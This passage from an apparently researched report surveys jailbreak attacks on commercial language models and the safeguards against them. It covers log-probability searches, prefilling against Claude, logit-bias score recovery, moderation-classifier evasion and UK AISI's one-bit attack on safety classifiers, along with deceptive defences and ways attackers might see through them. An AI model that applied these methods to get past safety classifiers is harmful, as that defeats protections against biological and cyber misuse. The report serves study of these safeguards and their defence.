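These gains came from long searches. Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 changes per attempt and up to ten attempts per request, although one attempt was usually enough. They also compared searching with not searching, so the gains don't show how a text-only search would have done on the same targets. (Zhang and colleagues later got 100% on GPT-4 Turbo by asking the target to compare candidates.)

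### What the attackers did about Claude

Anthropic's API returned no log-probabilities in 2024, so the same team couldn't run the search on Claude models and used two substitutes. The first was to send Claude an input they had tuned on GPT-4. The second was *prefilling*, an API option that let the caller write the beginning of the model's reply. The table gives the attack success rate for each.

| Model | Input tuned on GPT-4 | Prefilled reply |
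|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 98% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96% | 100% |

The first column suggests that one company's log-probabilities can help attackers against another company's models. Anthropic withheld its log-probabilities, and the attackers used OpenAI's instead. It is unclear how much OpenAI's log-probabilities helped, because the transferred input included the handwritten template, which had already broken GPT-3.5 Turbo by itself. Two of the six models resisted the attack completely.

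The log-probability search aimed to make the model open its reply with an agreeable phrase, but prefilling let the caller write that phrase directly, so the missing log-probabilities no longer mattered. Claude 2.1 was the hardest to jailbreak, requiring up to 100 attempts per request, and GPT-4 wrongly classified several of its replies as jailbreaks. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are little evidence of how their successors would do. They do show that a provider gains little by hiding the score for an outcome that callers can produce themselves.

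### Weighing a hidden number

An API may report no log-probabilities but still accept a logit bias. When a caller sets the temperature to zero, the model picks the token with the highest score, so the reply shows which token scored highest but not by how much.

A balance scale also shows only which side is heavier, but a shopkeeper can use it to find the weight of a bag of flour by testing the bag against known weights. Here the bias is the known weight. If a token trails the top token by a hidden margin, and adding 5 doesn't put it first but adding 10 does, the margin is between 5 and 10.

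If the margin is between 0 and 100, the largest bias that OpenAI's API accepts, each test at the middle of the remaining range halves it. The attacker needs ten queries to narrow the range to 100 divided by 1,024, or just under 0.1. An API with log-probabilities would have supplied the margin in one query.

An attacker needs 14 queries to narrow the range to 0.01 and only three more to narrow it to 0.001. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule that the number of queries grows with the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the error the attacker will accept.

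An error of 0.1 would usually be small enough for a search. Even the official numbers were slightly noisy. When Hayase and colleagues sent GPT-3.5 the same input and the same eight-token target 1,000 times, the total log-probability varied with a standard deviation of 0.068. Measuring each of the eight tokens to within a range of 0.1 would produce a total error of about 0.4 at worst, while the best and worst candidates that their search kept in reserve typically differed by at least 3.

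A simple method needs ten queries. Carlini and colleagues tested better methods, which adjust the bias on several tokens at once, and measured the average number of queries each needed per recovered value.

| What the API reveals | Queries per value | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|
| Top five log-probabilities, which the bias affects | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| Top log-probability only | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Winning token only, one token tested at a time | 10.0 | 7.2 |
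| Winning token only, best method | 3.7 | 18.0 |

Without log-probabilities, the best method needed about 15 times as many queries as the best method with them. Carlini's team calculated that no method without log-probabilities could need fewer than half as many queries as theirs, so hiding log-probabilities multiplies the queries an attacker needs to recover whole lists of scores by at least seven. The increase might be smaller for an attacker who only wants to know whether one input scores higher than another, which takes a single bit per comparison.

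Better methods can also reduce the number of values an attacker needs. Nazir and colleagues developed a method for recovering hidden prompts from a model's log-probabilities. An earlier method used the value of every token in the vocabulary, or 100,277 values for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Theirs would need only about 4,600, because a few thousand internal numbers determine all the scores, which is the same fact the layer-stealing attack relies on. This 22-fold reduction would more than offset a 15-fold rise in the price of each value. By also reading values from many steps of the reply, they recovered 51% of hidden prompts exactly on an open Llama 2 model, compared with 23% for the best earlier method.

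A provider can close this route by removing the logit bias, though some developers depend on it. Carlini and colleagues warn that other settings, such as the temperature or the number of tokens the model can choose from, might then leak the same information. In August 2026, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* showed that outsiders could also recover hidden reasoning from models by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

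### Scores from moderation and training services

A company may hide its language model's log-probabilities but expose similar numbers through another service. OpenAI, for example, runs a moderation service that checks any text for harmful content. When Hayase and colleagues tested it in early 2024, the service was free and returned a yes-or-no flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm.

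They added a short string of tokens to each harmful sentence and searched for a string that lowered the sum of the scores. OpenAI doesn't publish the thresholds above which a score triggers a flag, but the search could work without them, because lowering all the scores eventually brings each one below its threshold. About 34% of the sentences weren't flagged to begin with. After ten rounds of searching, 83.8% weren't flagged with a 5-token string and 91.4% weren't flagged with a 20-token string.

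The team also looked for one string that would work on any sentence. They tuned it on 20 sentences and tried it on the other 554, where 99.2% drew no flag. This took 2,000 requests, and the service scored 64,000 texts. A 5-token string needed 40,000 requests, or 1.28 million texts, and reached 94.8%. Because each request carried 32 texts, a limit that counts requests would have missed most of this activity.

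An input that evades a moderation service is only a jailbreak if the language model also complies. Evasion matters more if the provider uses the same classifier to guard its chatbot, because an attacker could then prepare an input on the free service before sending it to the chatbot. Hayase's team didn't try this. They also didn't repeat the search with the flags alone, so their results don't show how much the scores contributed. OpenAI still returns category scores on request.

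Fine-tuning services are a less obvious source of log-probabilities. A developer uploads example inputs with the desired replies, and the company trains a copy of its model on them. Many such services report a *training loss*, which is usually the average log-probability per token of the desired replies, with the sign flipped. A loss of 2 on an eight-token reply means a total log-probability of −16, or about a one in nine million chance that the model would have written that reply. A company that has removed log-probabilities from its main API may therefore still reveal their average through its fine-tuning service.

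The training loss has drawbacks as a guide for an attacker's search. Each reading requires a training job instead of a quick call, the reported loss may cover many examples at once, and training changes the model the attacker is trying to measure. A provider can make the loss even less useful to attackers by reporting only averages over large batches, a change most honest developers would hardly notice.

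### Google offers log-probabilities and takes them back

Google at first did the opposite. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a thread on Google's developer forum from the period of Gemini 1.5 and 2.0, one user complained of reaching the daily limit on requests with log-probabilities after three calls. A cap that low allows a brief test of the feature but not a search of thousands of queries.

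In July 2025, Google made log-probabilities available for Gemini models on Vertex AI, its cloud platform for developers. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced the feature and presented it as a way to see why a model had preferred one word to another. According to an earlier version of Google's *Content generation parameters*, developers could get the log-probabilities of one to five candidate tokens at each step.

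Google stopped returning log-probabilities for its Gemini 3.X models. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reported that log-probability requests to Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had started failing that day, with a message that the model didn't support them. Another developer found that they had stopped working on Gemini 2.5 too, although that failure seems to have been temporary. After Gemini 3.6 Flash came out in July 2026, J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether the absence was a bug or deliberate, and mentioned that the feature still worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash. J_Kvt was told that this was working as intended and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models".

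Google has removed log-probabilities from only some of its documentation. The Japanese version of its parameter guide, *コンテンツ生成パラメータ*, no longer has an entry for them, but the technical reference for the same platform still listed the fields for requesting them. A developer reports in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* that Google's newer Interactions API omits these fields.

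The forum answer gives no reason, and security may not have been the main one. In July 2026 Google also deprecated the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words, so it may have been removing options that few developers used. Removing those settings would also block some of the indirect leaks that Carlini and colleagues warned about.

### Access in late 2026

At OpenAI, access to log-probabilities now depends on whether a model reasons before it answers. In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers that they must remove log-probabilities from a request unless they have switched reasoning off. Three models allow developers to do that, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so those two return no log-probabilities.

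| Models | Log-probabilities | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | Reasoning can't be switched off |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off | Up to 20 tokens per position where the model supports the feature |
| Gemini 3 series | No | None of the 3.x models, according to the forum answer |
| Gemini 2.5 series | Yes, according to users | Gemini API open only to people who had already used these models |

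The link between reasoning and restricted log-probabilities is older than GPT-6, and users in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* trace it to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers got log-probabilities from GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 by switching reasoning off. On some of these models, however, requesting two or more alternative tokens caused a server error. One user's request for 20 alternatives later worked on GPT-5.4 but failed on its mini version, so the problem looks more like a fault than a deliberate policy.

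Like Google, OpenAI may have restricted log-probabilities only partly to slow attackers. The same OpenAI instruction also covers temperature and nucleus sampling, settings that return no information to the caller. A log-probability also means something different when a model reasons before answering, because it measures how likely the model was to choose a word after the reasoning had already settled most of the answer.

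In September 2026, Google restricted the Gemini 2.5 models in its Gemini API to existing users, citing capacity. New customers of that API can therefore no longer get the models that still return log-probabilities. Anthropic has long offered less than either company. Andriushchenko and colleagues found no log-probabilities in Anthropic's API in 2024, and Zhang and colleagues still described it as text-only in 2025.

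OpenAI's most capable GPT-6 model, GPT-6 Astra, thus withholds log-probabilities, while smaller models in the same family may still supply them. An attacker could tune an input on a smaller model and send it to Astra, much as Andriushchenko's team transferred inputs from GPT-4 to Claude. The team's results are a poor guide to how often this would work today. Their attacks succeeded almost every time on four of the six Claude models and never on the other two, though the team had no log-probabilities from any of them.

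## Tests of deployed safeguards that answer only yes or no

Even if a company hides log-probabilities, reasoning and classifier scores, and gives no reason when it blocks a message, the attacker still sees whether the message got through. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models and their safeguards, published the results of automated searches that used only this information. Its researchers attacked the safety classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI use against requests for help with biological misuse. Both attacks worked, and neither cost more than $330 in queries.

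### What the searches cost and achieved

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) targeted the classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 in November 2025. Anthropic calls its system Constitutional Classifiers because it trains them on examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden content. The figures below come from the paper, except for the cost per query, which is calculated from them.

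| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback per query | Flagged or not | Flagged or not |
| Queries | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost | $330 | $210 |
| Cost per query | $0.0005 | $0.00026 |
| Average score without the attack | 0% | 0% |
| Average score with the attack | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Best score in 50 queries per question | 39.9% | 94.3% |

A dollar therefore bought 2,000 queries against Anthropic's classifiers and about 3,800 against OpenAI's. The scores come from a rubric, a checklist of specific technical details that a harmful answer would contain. The researchers scored replies to questions that hadn't been used in the searches, so each search had produced a *universal jailbreak*, which works on many forbidden requests without a new search for each.

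The averages exclude empty replies. If half of GPT-5's replies had been empty, its average over all replies would have been about 38%. But an attacker can ask again after an empty reply, so excluding empty replies exaggerates the attack's reliability more than its danger.

The gap between 25.5% and 75.6% doesn't show that Anthropic had the stronger classifier, because the researchers used different questions for the two systems. The attack on Sonnet 4.5 also had to get both the question and the answer past the classifiers, while the attack on GPT-5 targeted a classifier that checks inputs. Simple further prompting meant to draw out fuller answers raised the Sonnet 4.5 average to 68% and the best score in 50 queries to 80.4%, so much of the original shortfall came from answers that lacked detail.

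Jailbreaks often make answers worse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) measured this with two other attacks that disguise both the request and the reply. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a graduate-level science test fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. A count of messages that got past a filter would not reflect this loss, so the rubric scores are more informative.

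How much an attacker learns from a flag depends on the query that produced it. UK AISI also attacked a much simpler classifier, built by prompting GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. Random attempts never succeeded against it, but the attack that later broke the commercial systems succeeded after 25,000 to 30,000 queries. The commercial systems took roughly 20 to 30 times as many.

### The conditions behind the result

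The accounts that UK AISI used were exempt from bans. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a shorter write-up of the work, acknowledges that repeated flags would probably get a standard account banned. An ordinary attacker would have needed a supply of new accounts or a way to avoid notice, and the $330 and $210 costs include neither.

They don't include labour either. The attack took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with UK AISI's help. A few weeks of that researcher's salary would cost far more than the queries. But most of this is a one-time cost, and an attacker with working software could use it against another classifier for little more than the price of the queries.

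The searches also targeted only the classifiers. To get past the models' own refusals, the researchers used a jailbreak found by a person, and they describe such jailbreaks as much easier to develop than attacks on the classifiers. That was a fair description of models in 2025, but if a model refused more reliably, getting past its refusals would be a second hard problem for the attacker.

Davies and colleagues didn't test classifiers whose verdicts vary a lot at random. A search that relies on flags might need many more queries if individual flags were unreliable, but these results don't show how many.

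UK AISI withheld the attack text, the code and some details of the method to make misuse harder, so outsiders can't check the query counts. Anthropic and OpenAI reproduced the attack with UK AISI, which makes the main result hard to doubt. Anthropic also confirmed that the attack would have met the standard for a universal jailbreak in its bug bounty, which pays people for finding weaknesses.

UK AISI told both companies about the attack at least six weeks before publication, and both developed countermeasures against it. The figures are for their systems as of November 2025.

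### What people had found by hand

Before this, the best evidence on Constitutional Classifiers came from *red-teaming*, in which a company invites people to attack its system. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two such contests. The first offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions. According to the research paper of the same name, 183 of the 405 people Anthropic invited took an active part. They spent more than 3,000 hours over two months and found no universal jailbreak. The prototype they attacked also refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

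Anthropic then opened an improved version to the public for a week in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats over about 3,700 hours. Four of them got through all eight questions, all in the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one of the four had a fully universal jailbreak. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

UK AISI's search against Sonnet 4.5 made a little over twice as many queries as there were chats in that contest. But the contest's participants got more feedback, because they could read the replies and an automatic grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough to count. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find this out. An attacker could run their own grader instead, but Anthropic's compared each reply with one from a model without safeguards, and most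 attackers wouldn't have such a model. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could have responded to successful attacks.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how these two government bodies also tested several versions of the classifiers before Anthropic used them on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The findings, summarised by the law firm Burges Salmon, included universal jailbreaks and led Anthropic to change the system's architecture.

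Cunningham and colleagues report how later versions performed against human testers. They define a *high-risk vulnerability* as a single attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. A universal jailbreak must do this for all eight.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts per vulnerability | Universal jailbreaks |
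|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads the reply alongside the prompt | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 1 |
| Cheap screening first, then a stronger classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 0 |
| Screening by a probe inside the model, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 0 |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break the newest version and found one high-risk vulnerability. Its record looks best, but it also had the fewest attempts. If it were no harder to break than the oldest version, there would still be about a 15% chance that at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities found across the two versions would be in the newest.

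The zero in the third row also depends on who was searching for jailbreaks. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and substantial effort. A system can therefore resist most people who enter a bounty and still be broken by a few specialists with better tools.

UK AISI probably didn't attack the newest version. Its test dates from 27 November 2025, and Anthropic ran that version on Sonnet 4.5's traffic from 1 December in a shadow deployment. This normally means recording a system's decisions without enforcing them.

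On the oldest version, human testers found about one universal jailbreak per 174,000 attempts, while UK AISI's automated search used 660,000 queries, roughly four times as many. People would be expected to need fewer attempts because they can read a reply and draw on what they know. The versions and questions differed, so the ratio means little. But the human attempts took thousands of hours of skilled work, and software can send another 100,000 queries unattended.

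### Newer safeguards and better-informed testers

In 2026 UK AISI also tested newer safeguards, mostly with requests for help with cyberattacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, describes a universal jailbreak that took six hours of expert work and succeeded on every malicious request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from checking the final version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. The jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact.

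We can learn little from the GPT-5.6 result about attackers who see only flags, because OpenAI gave UK AISI the safety monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of its policies and the classifiers' verdicts in real time. Testing with this much access is a good way to find weaknesses before launch, but it doesn't show how long the same experts would have needed without it.

ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5* quotes Anthropic as saying that a bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak for the model, and that outside specialists found none either. But within a few hours, UK AISI found a jailbreak that worked for single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. After about two days, it could get the model to carry out several malicious steps in a row, though not a complete long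 task. UK AISI cautioned that these times came from a short, unusual test and don't measure how Fable 5 compares with other models.

Anthropic explains that when Fable 5's cyber classifiers flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. An answer from a less capable model is better than a refusal for users whose requests the classifiers flag by mistake. But an attacker who can tell which model replied still learns whether the classifiers flagged the request.

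OpenAI added *activation classifiers* with GPT-5.6. These monitor the numbers inside the model as it writes. If they find signs that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the reply for a separate check. OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised AI chip) to search for universal jailbreaks. With the best one it found, the model initially solved 10.0% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark with the safeguards on, compared with 83.0% with blocking turned off. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the model solved none using that attack, though this is only weak evidence that they would stop new attacks.

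With GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI also made the model itself much harder to jailbreak. OpenAI reports that, on a fixed set of jailbreaks for severe biological requests, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 10.3% and Astra resisted 98.2%. On the cyber set, the reported rate rose from 59.0% to 91.5%. UK AISI's one-bit attack had relied on an easy jailbreak for the underlying model, which Astra's training may have blocked. However, results on a fixed set can't show how hard it would be to find a new jailbreak.

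Four private red-teaming organisations also attacked Astra, and could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which require an attack to get past the policies while preserving the model's ability to do the task. In its own searches, OpenAI had access to Astra's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. It found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and took measures against them.

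Some of the companies' changes affect how long an attacker can keep trying. Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the safeguards now make better use of context from other conversations. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin, accepting that its classifiers would block some harmless requests. It reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of that model.

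Breaking the best-protected systems takes more work than it used to. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that, of two models released six months apart, one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other for certain kinds of request. UK AISI had still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. No one seems to have published a result for the one-bit attack against the safeguards of GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra or the Fable models.

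### What hiding the scores bought

Measuring how much hiding the scores slowed the attack would require running the same search on the same classifier with and without visible scores. UK AISI didn't do this with the commercial systems. The nearest comparison is the attack by Hayase and colleagues on OpenAI's moderation service, which returned scores. That search checked 64,000 texts, and the one-bit search against GPT-5 took 12.5 times as many queries. GPT-5's classifier was newer and more specialised, so some of that difference, perhaps most of it, is unrelated to the missing scores.

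At a twentieth of a cent per query, the search against Sonnet 4.5 cost $330. If visible scores had made it a hundred times shorter, it would have cost $3.30. That saving would hardly have mattered to the attacker's budget, so hiding the scores can't price out an attacker when queries cost this little.

The extra queries matter more because the provider can see them. Anthropic's newest classifiers flag about one query in 2,000 in ordinary traffic, so 660,000 ordinary queries would produce about 330 flags. UK AISI says its search produced a great many flags but doesn't give the number. If one query in ten was flagged, the total would be 66,000, while a search a hundred times shorter would have produced 660. Hiding the scores made the attacker run a much larger and more visible search, but it didn't prevent a jailbreak, because UK AISI's exempt accounts could keep sending queries.

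## Experiments that falsify or blur the feedback

A successful jailbreak shows the attacker which attempt worked, however little else the provider reveals. A target can take away this feedback too by refusing a request but giving a false answer that seems to comply. The attacker must then check the content to find out whether the attempt failed.

Several research teams have built defences that falsify or blur the feedback attackers receive. Their experiments also test how much attacks depend on feedback, since false replies shouldn't hurt an attack that ignores the target's replies.

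### Fake successes

Zhao and colleagues call their defence ProAct. It replaces refusals with fake answers in three steps and leaves other replies alone:

1. A judge model on the provider's side recognises the refusal and reduces the request to a topic of a few words.
2. A second model sees only this topic and writes an answer that looks like compliance but contains nothing usable. This may be a confident opening followed by a string of emoji or code characters that supposedly encode the instructions.
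3. A third model grades the fake as an attacker's judge might. If the fake fails, the second model gets the grader's reasons and tries again, until a fake passes or the system reaches its limit.

An attack that stops at its first apparent success will stop at a fake success. The table gives average success rates over six target models and four collections of harmful requests. DAGR, PAIR and TAP each search for a single prompt, while X-Teaming spreads the request over a conversation.

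| Attack | Without ProAct | With ProAct | Highest rate with ProAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 34% | 0.6% | 4% |
| TAP | 42% | 4% | 21% |
| DAGR | 78% | 21% | 46% |
| X-Teaming | 85% | 42% | 80% |

Zhao's team must have counted attacks that ended on a fake as failures, because otherwise the defence would have raised the success rates.

ProAct nearly eliminated PAIR's successes but did much less against X-Teaming. ProAct acts only after the target refuses, and a conversation can escalate without provoking a refusal. On AIR-Bench, a collection of requests based on regulations and company policies, X-Teaming's success rate against Llama 3 8B fell only from 95% to 74%. Against GPT-OSS-20B, another open model, it fell from 89% to 11% on a sample of 100 requests. But on all 3,817 AIR-Bench requests, X-Teaming still succeeded 29.7% of the time against that model.

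The paper attributes an average of 69% of successful defences on AIR-Bench to early stopping, meaning that the attack's judge mistook a fake jailbreak for a real one and ended the search. A simple average of the paper's table gives 74%. Many of those attacks would have failed anyway. PAIR succeeded on only 7% of these requests against GPT-OSS-20B without any defence, yet the paper attributes 74% of PAIR's failures with ProAct to early stopping.

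The results for DAGR are better evidence that fakes do more than end searches. ProAct cut DAGR's success rate on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 from 92% to 27%, so 73 in every 100 attacks failed. About 30 of those failures (41%) are explained by early stopping. The other 43 attacks failed for some other reason, compared with 8 in 100 without the defence. The fakes may have given the search less to learn from than real refusals would have.

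The experiment favoured the defence by using GPT-4.1 mini for both ProAct's grader and the attacks' judges, so ProAct tested its fakes on the same model it later had to deceive. A stronger judge might have been harder to deceive, but in a separate test on 100 fakes, GPT-5's average compliance score was only slightly lower than GPT-4.1 mini's (4.52 versus 4.80 out of 5).

Fake successes can also make an imperfect filter more useful. Suppose a filter misses one attempt in ten, and every attempt it misses succeeds. An attacker who makes 20 attempts has an 88% chance of getting at least one through. If a fake success persuades the attacker to stop the first time the filter catches an attempt, the chance is only 10%, because the first attempt has to get past the filter. Zhao and colleagues found some support for this on GPT-4.1 mini. An output filter alone held X-Teaming's success rate to 8% to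 26%, depending on the collection, and adding ProAct reduced it to 0% to 2%. DAGR still had a success rate of 30% to 41% with both in place.

### Rewording every reply

Gong and colleagues' D-Judge rewords every reply before it leaves the API, without trying to recognise attacks. They trained the rewriting model to make replies sound more harmful. A second model checks that the original and reworded versions each imply the other. If they don't, the rewriter tries again, up to five times.

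The researchers trained the rewriter on sets of replies with the same meaning but different scores from Llama Guard. It first learned to turn a milder version into a stronger one, and then to prefer whichever of two versions scored higher. In one example, a user asks whether there are ways to download copyrighted material illegally. The original reply describes what some people do and the penalties they face. The reworded reply tells the reader to use these methods and accept the penalties. Llama Guard's estimated probability that the reply was unsafe rose from 47% to almost 100%, and a judge's score rose from 3 to 4 out of 5.

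An attack that relies on such scores will treat a harmless early reply as progress and build its next prompts on it. The table shows how often five conversational attacks on GPT-4o succeeded on 159 HarmBench requests. Gong's team judged success from GPT-4o's reply when the attack ended, using the version written before the rewording.

| Attack | No defence | ProAct | D-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 81.8% | 72.9% | 12.0% |
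| Chain of Attack | 75.5% | 43.4% | 6.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 37.1% | 34.2% | 2.5% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 24.1% | 18.5% | 5.0% |
| X-Teaming | 73.0% | 43.0% | 17.0% |
| Average | 58.3% | 42.4% | 8.6% |

ProAct hardly affected Crescendo, an attack that starts with innocent questions and escalates gradually. These results come from a rival team, but they fit the explanation that ProAct needs a refusal to act on.

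D-Judge did less well against attacks that search for a single prompt. On AdvBench requests, PAIR's success rate fell from 64.0% to 30.0% and TAP's from 80.2% to 36.0%.

Some of D-Judge's effect also comes from ending searches too soon. To measure how much, Gong and colleagues let X-Teaming continue after a reply had received the top score. D-Judge still cut X-Teaming's success rate from 73.0% to 30.8%. This 42-point drop is about three-quarters of the 56-point drop when the attack could stop early.

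They also trained a version that made replies sound less harmful, which would tend to prolong a search. X-Teaming's success rate fell to 34.8%, while the average number of refinement steps rose from 7.56 to 10.44. Wrong scores in either direction therefore hurt the attack, which is good but not conclusive evidence that X-Teaming depends on accurate feedback. An attacker who sends the conversation back with each new message may also be sending the reworded replies, which could change how the target responds. The attack also still worked on about a third of requests despite the misleading scores.

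### Wasting the attacker's time

Other defences are designed to keep an attacker busy. *HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of four models. One stalls with ambiguous replies, another offers advice that sounds useful but isn't, a third analyses the attack, and the fourth coordinates the others. In tests on four older models, attacks succeeded between 6% and 14% of the time, compared with between 11% and 26% under the best competing defence for each model.

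These results provide little evidence about whether deception disrupts a search. The main test used 100 attack conversations prepared in advance, so the attacker's next message apparently didn't depend on the last reply. Li and colleagues report that the system misled attackers in 53% to 67% of cases, but these are cases where judge models classed the replies as misleading, which doesn't show that any attacker believed them.

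The estimates of wasted effort are also hard to reconcile. In one passage, attackers use 39% to 62% more effort on GPT-3.5 Turbo than they would against other defences, and in another they use 19.8 times as much as in unspecified "baseline scenarios". *Active Honeypot Guardrail System* (2025) proposes a similar "bait model" that gives vague decoys and asks follow-up questions, but reports no large-scale measurements.

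### Changing the target during the search

A provider can also make accurate feedback go out of date. In the combination lock example, part of the combination would change whenever the lock caught a thief, so what the window had shown earlier would no longer be reliable.

Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin (2025), in *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*, put a small model in front of the target to rewrite each prompt. They first trained it to turn disguised requests back into plain ones, which the target is more likely to refuse. They then rewarded the small model when harmful prompts led to refusals and harmless ones led to good answers.

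The rewriter keeps learning while the service runs. If a reply contains any of 208 refusal phrases, the system treats the prompt as harmful and adjusts the rewriter to make a refusal more likely next time. This is meant to make slightly altered versions of the prompt fail too. Since an attacker's prompts resemble one another, many similar adjustments could push the rewriter too far in one direction. The system therefore splits each adjustment into a part that repeats earlier ones and a part that is new, and keeps only 1% of the repeated part. Without this step, attacks on Llama 3 succeeded 10.9 percentage points more often.

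The table averages the results for four attacks on GPT-4o mini and five on each of the other models, with Llama Guard as the grader.

| Target | No defence | Fixed rewriter | Rewriter that keeps learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 43% | 28% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 84% | 54% | 35% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94% | 55% | 32% |

The fixed rewriter provided more than half of the improvement on every target, and continued learning lowered attack success by another 15 to 23 points. That further drop may have come from the rewriter getting better at exposing disguised requests rather than from stale feedback, because it kept learning through a test set of about 2,000 harmful prompts. Continued learning also helped against two attacks that use fixed disguises and don't search. A cleaner test would let the rewriter learn from other people's attacks but freeze it during each new search.

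### Random errors

Providers could also add random errors to the feedback. Glukhov and colleagues proposed returning random safe messages, a technique adapted from privacy protection in surveys. This can enforce a strict limit on leakage only by making the service almost useless on the affected questions.

Milder randomness has a different weakness, which is that an attacker can repeat the query. Suppose a filter gives the wrong verdict 30% of the time, independently on each query. An attacker who sends the same input several times and takes the majority verdict will be wrong less often:

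| Copies sent | Chance that the majority verdict is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 5 | 16% |
| 11 | 8% |
| 31 | just under 1% |

If every query in UK AISI's search against Claude Sonnet 4.5 had needed 31 copies, the search would have taken about 20 million queries instead of 660,000 and cost about $10,000 instead of $330. The increase is a real obstacle, mainly because so many queries are hard to hide. An attacker could probably use fewer copies, since a search can succeed despite some wrong steps.

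But the filter would also block 30% of harmless messages, which is far too many. It would let through 30% of harmful ones, so an attacker could skip the search and resend a forbidden request until it got past.

A provider could avoid that by adding errors in one direction only, so that the filter sometimes blocks a message it would normally allow but never the reverse. This makes the filter's real decision much easier to work out, because a single reply that gets past proves that the filter allows the input. If the filter wrongly blocks 30% of allowed messages, the chance that it blocks the same one four times in a row is only 0.8%. Sending four copies gives the attacker roughly the certainty that took 31 before.

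Attackers can also use averaging to reduce the noise in scores. If a provider adds a random error with a standard deviation of 1 to a log-probability, the average of 100 readings has an error with a standard deviation of only 0.1. The provider could prevent this by giving the same input the same error every time, but the attacker could then make trivial changes to the input, such as adding a space, and average the readings from those versions.

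Repetition is less use against D-Judge, because its errors mostly point the same way and averaging doesn't remove a bias.

### Whether attackers can recover the signal

An attacker can respond to false replies by warning the judge. Gong and colleagues told X-Teaming's judge that the target's replies might have been reworded and asked it to be stricter. Against the defence, the attack succeeded 17.0% of the time with or without the warning, compared with 72.2% when there was no defence. The warned judge still could not see the original replies.

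Stricter grading rules didn't help much either. The rewording raised the scores of 56% of replies under StrongREJECT's rubric, which is meant to catch empty answers, and 56% under JailJudge, which combines the outputs of several models.

A better judge model did help. With the same four-point scale, X-Teaming's success rate under D-Judge depended heavily on which model did the judging:

| Attacker's judge | No defence | D-Judge |
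|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.6% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 59.8% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.2% | 34.8% |

With GPT-5.4 as its judge, the attack kept more than half of its original success rate. Attackers can choose the best judge available, so the GPT-4o results probably overstate how much protection D-Judge would give today.

ProAct's fakes may be easier to expose. A person or a simple program could decode the supposedly encoded instructions and find that they contain nothing. An attacker could also compare several answers to the same request, since real instructions should broadly agree and separately invented ones may not. Or the attacker could practise on a forbidden question whose answer they already know. Zhao and colleagues didn't test an attacker who used any of these checks.

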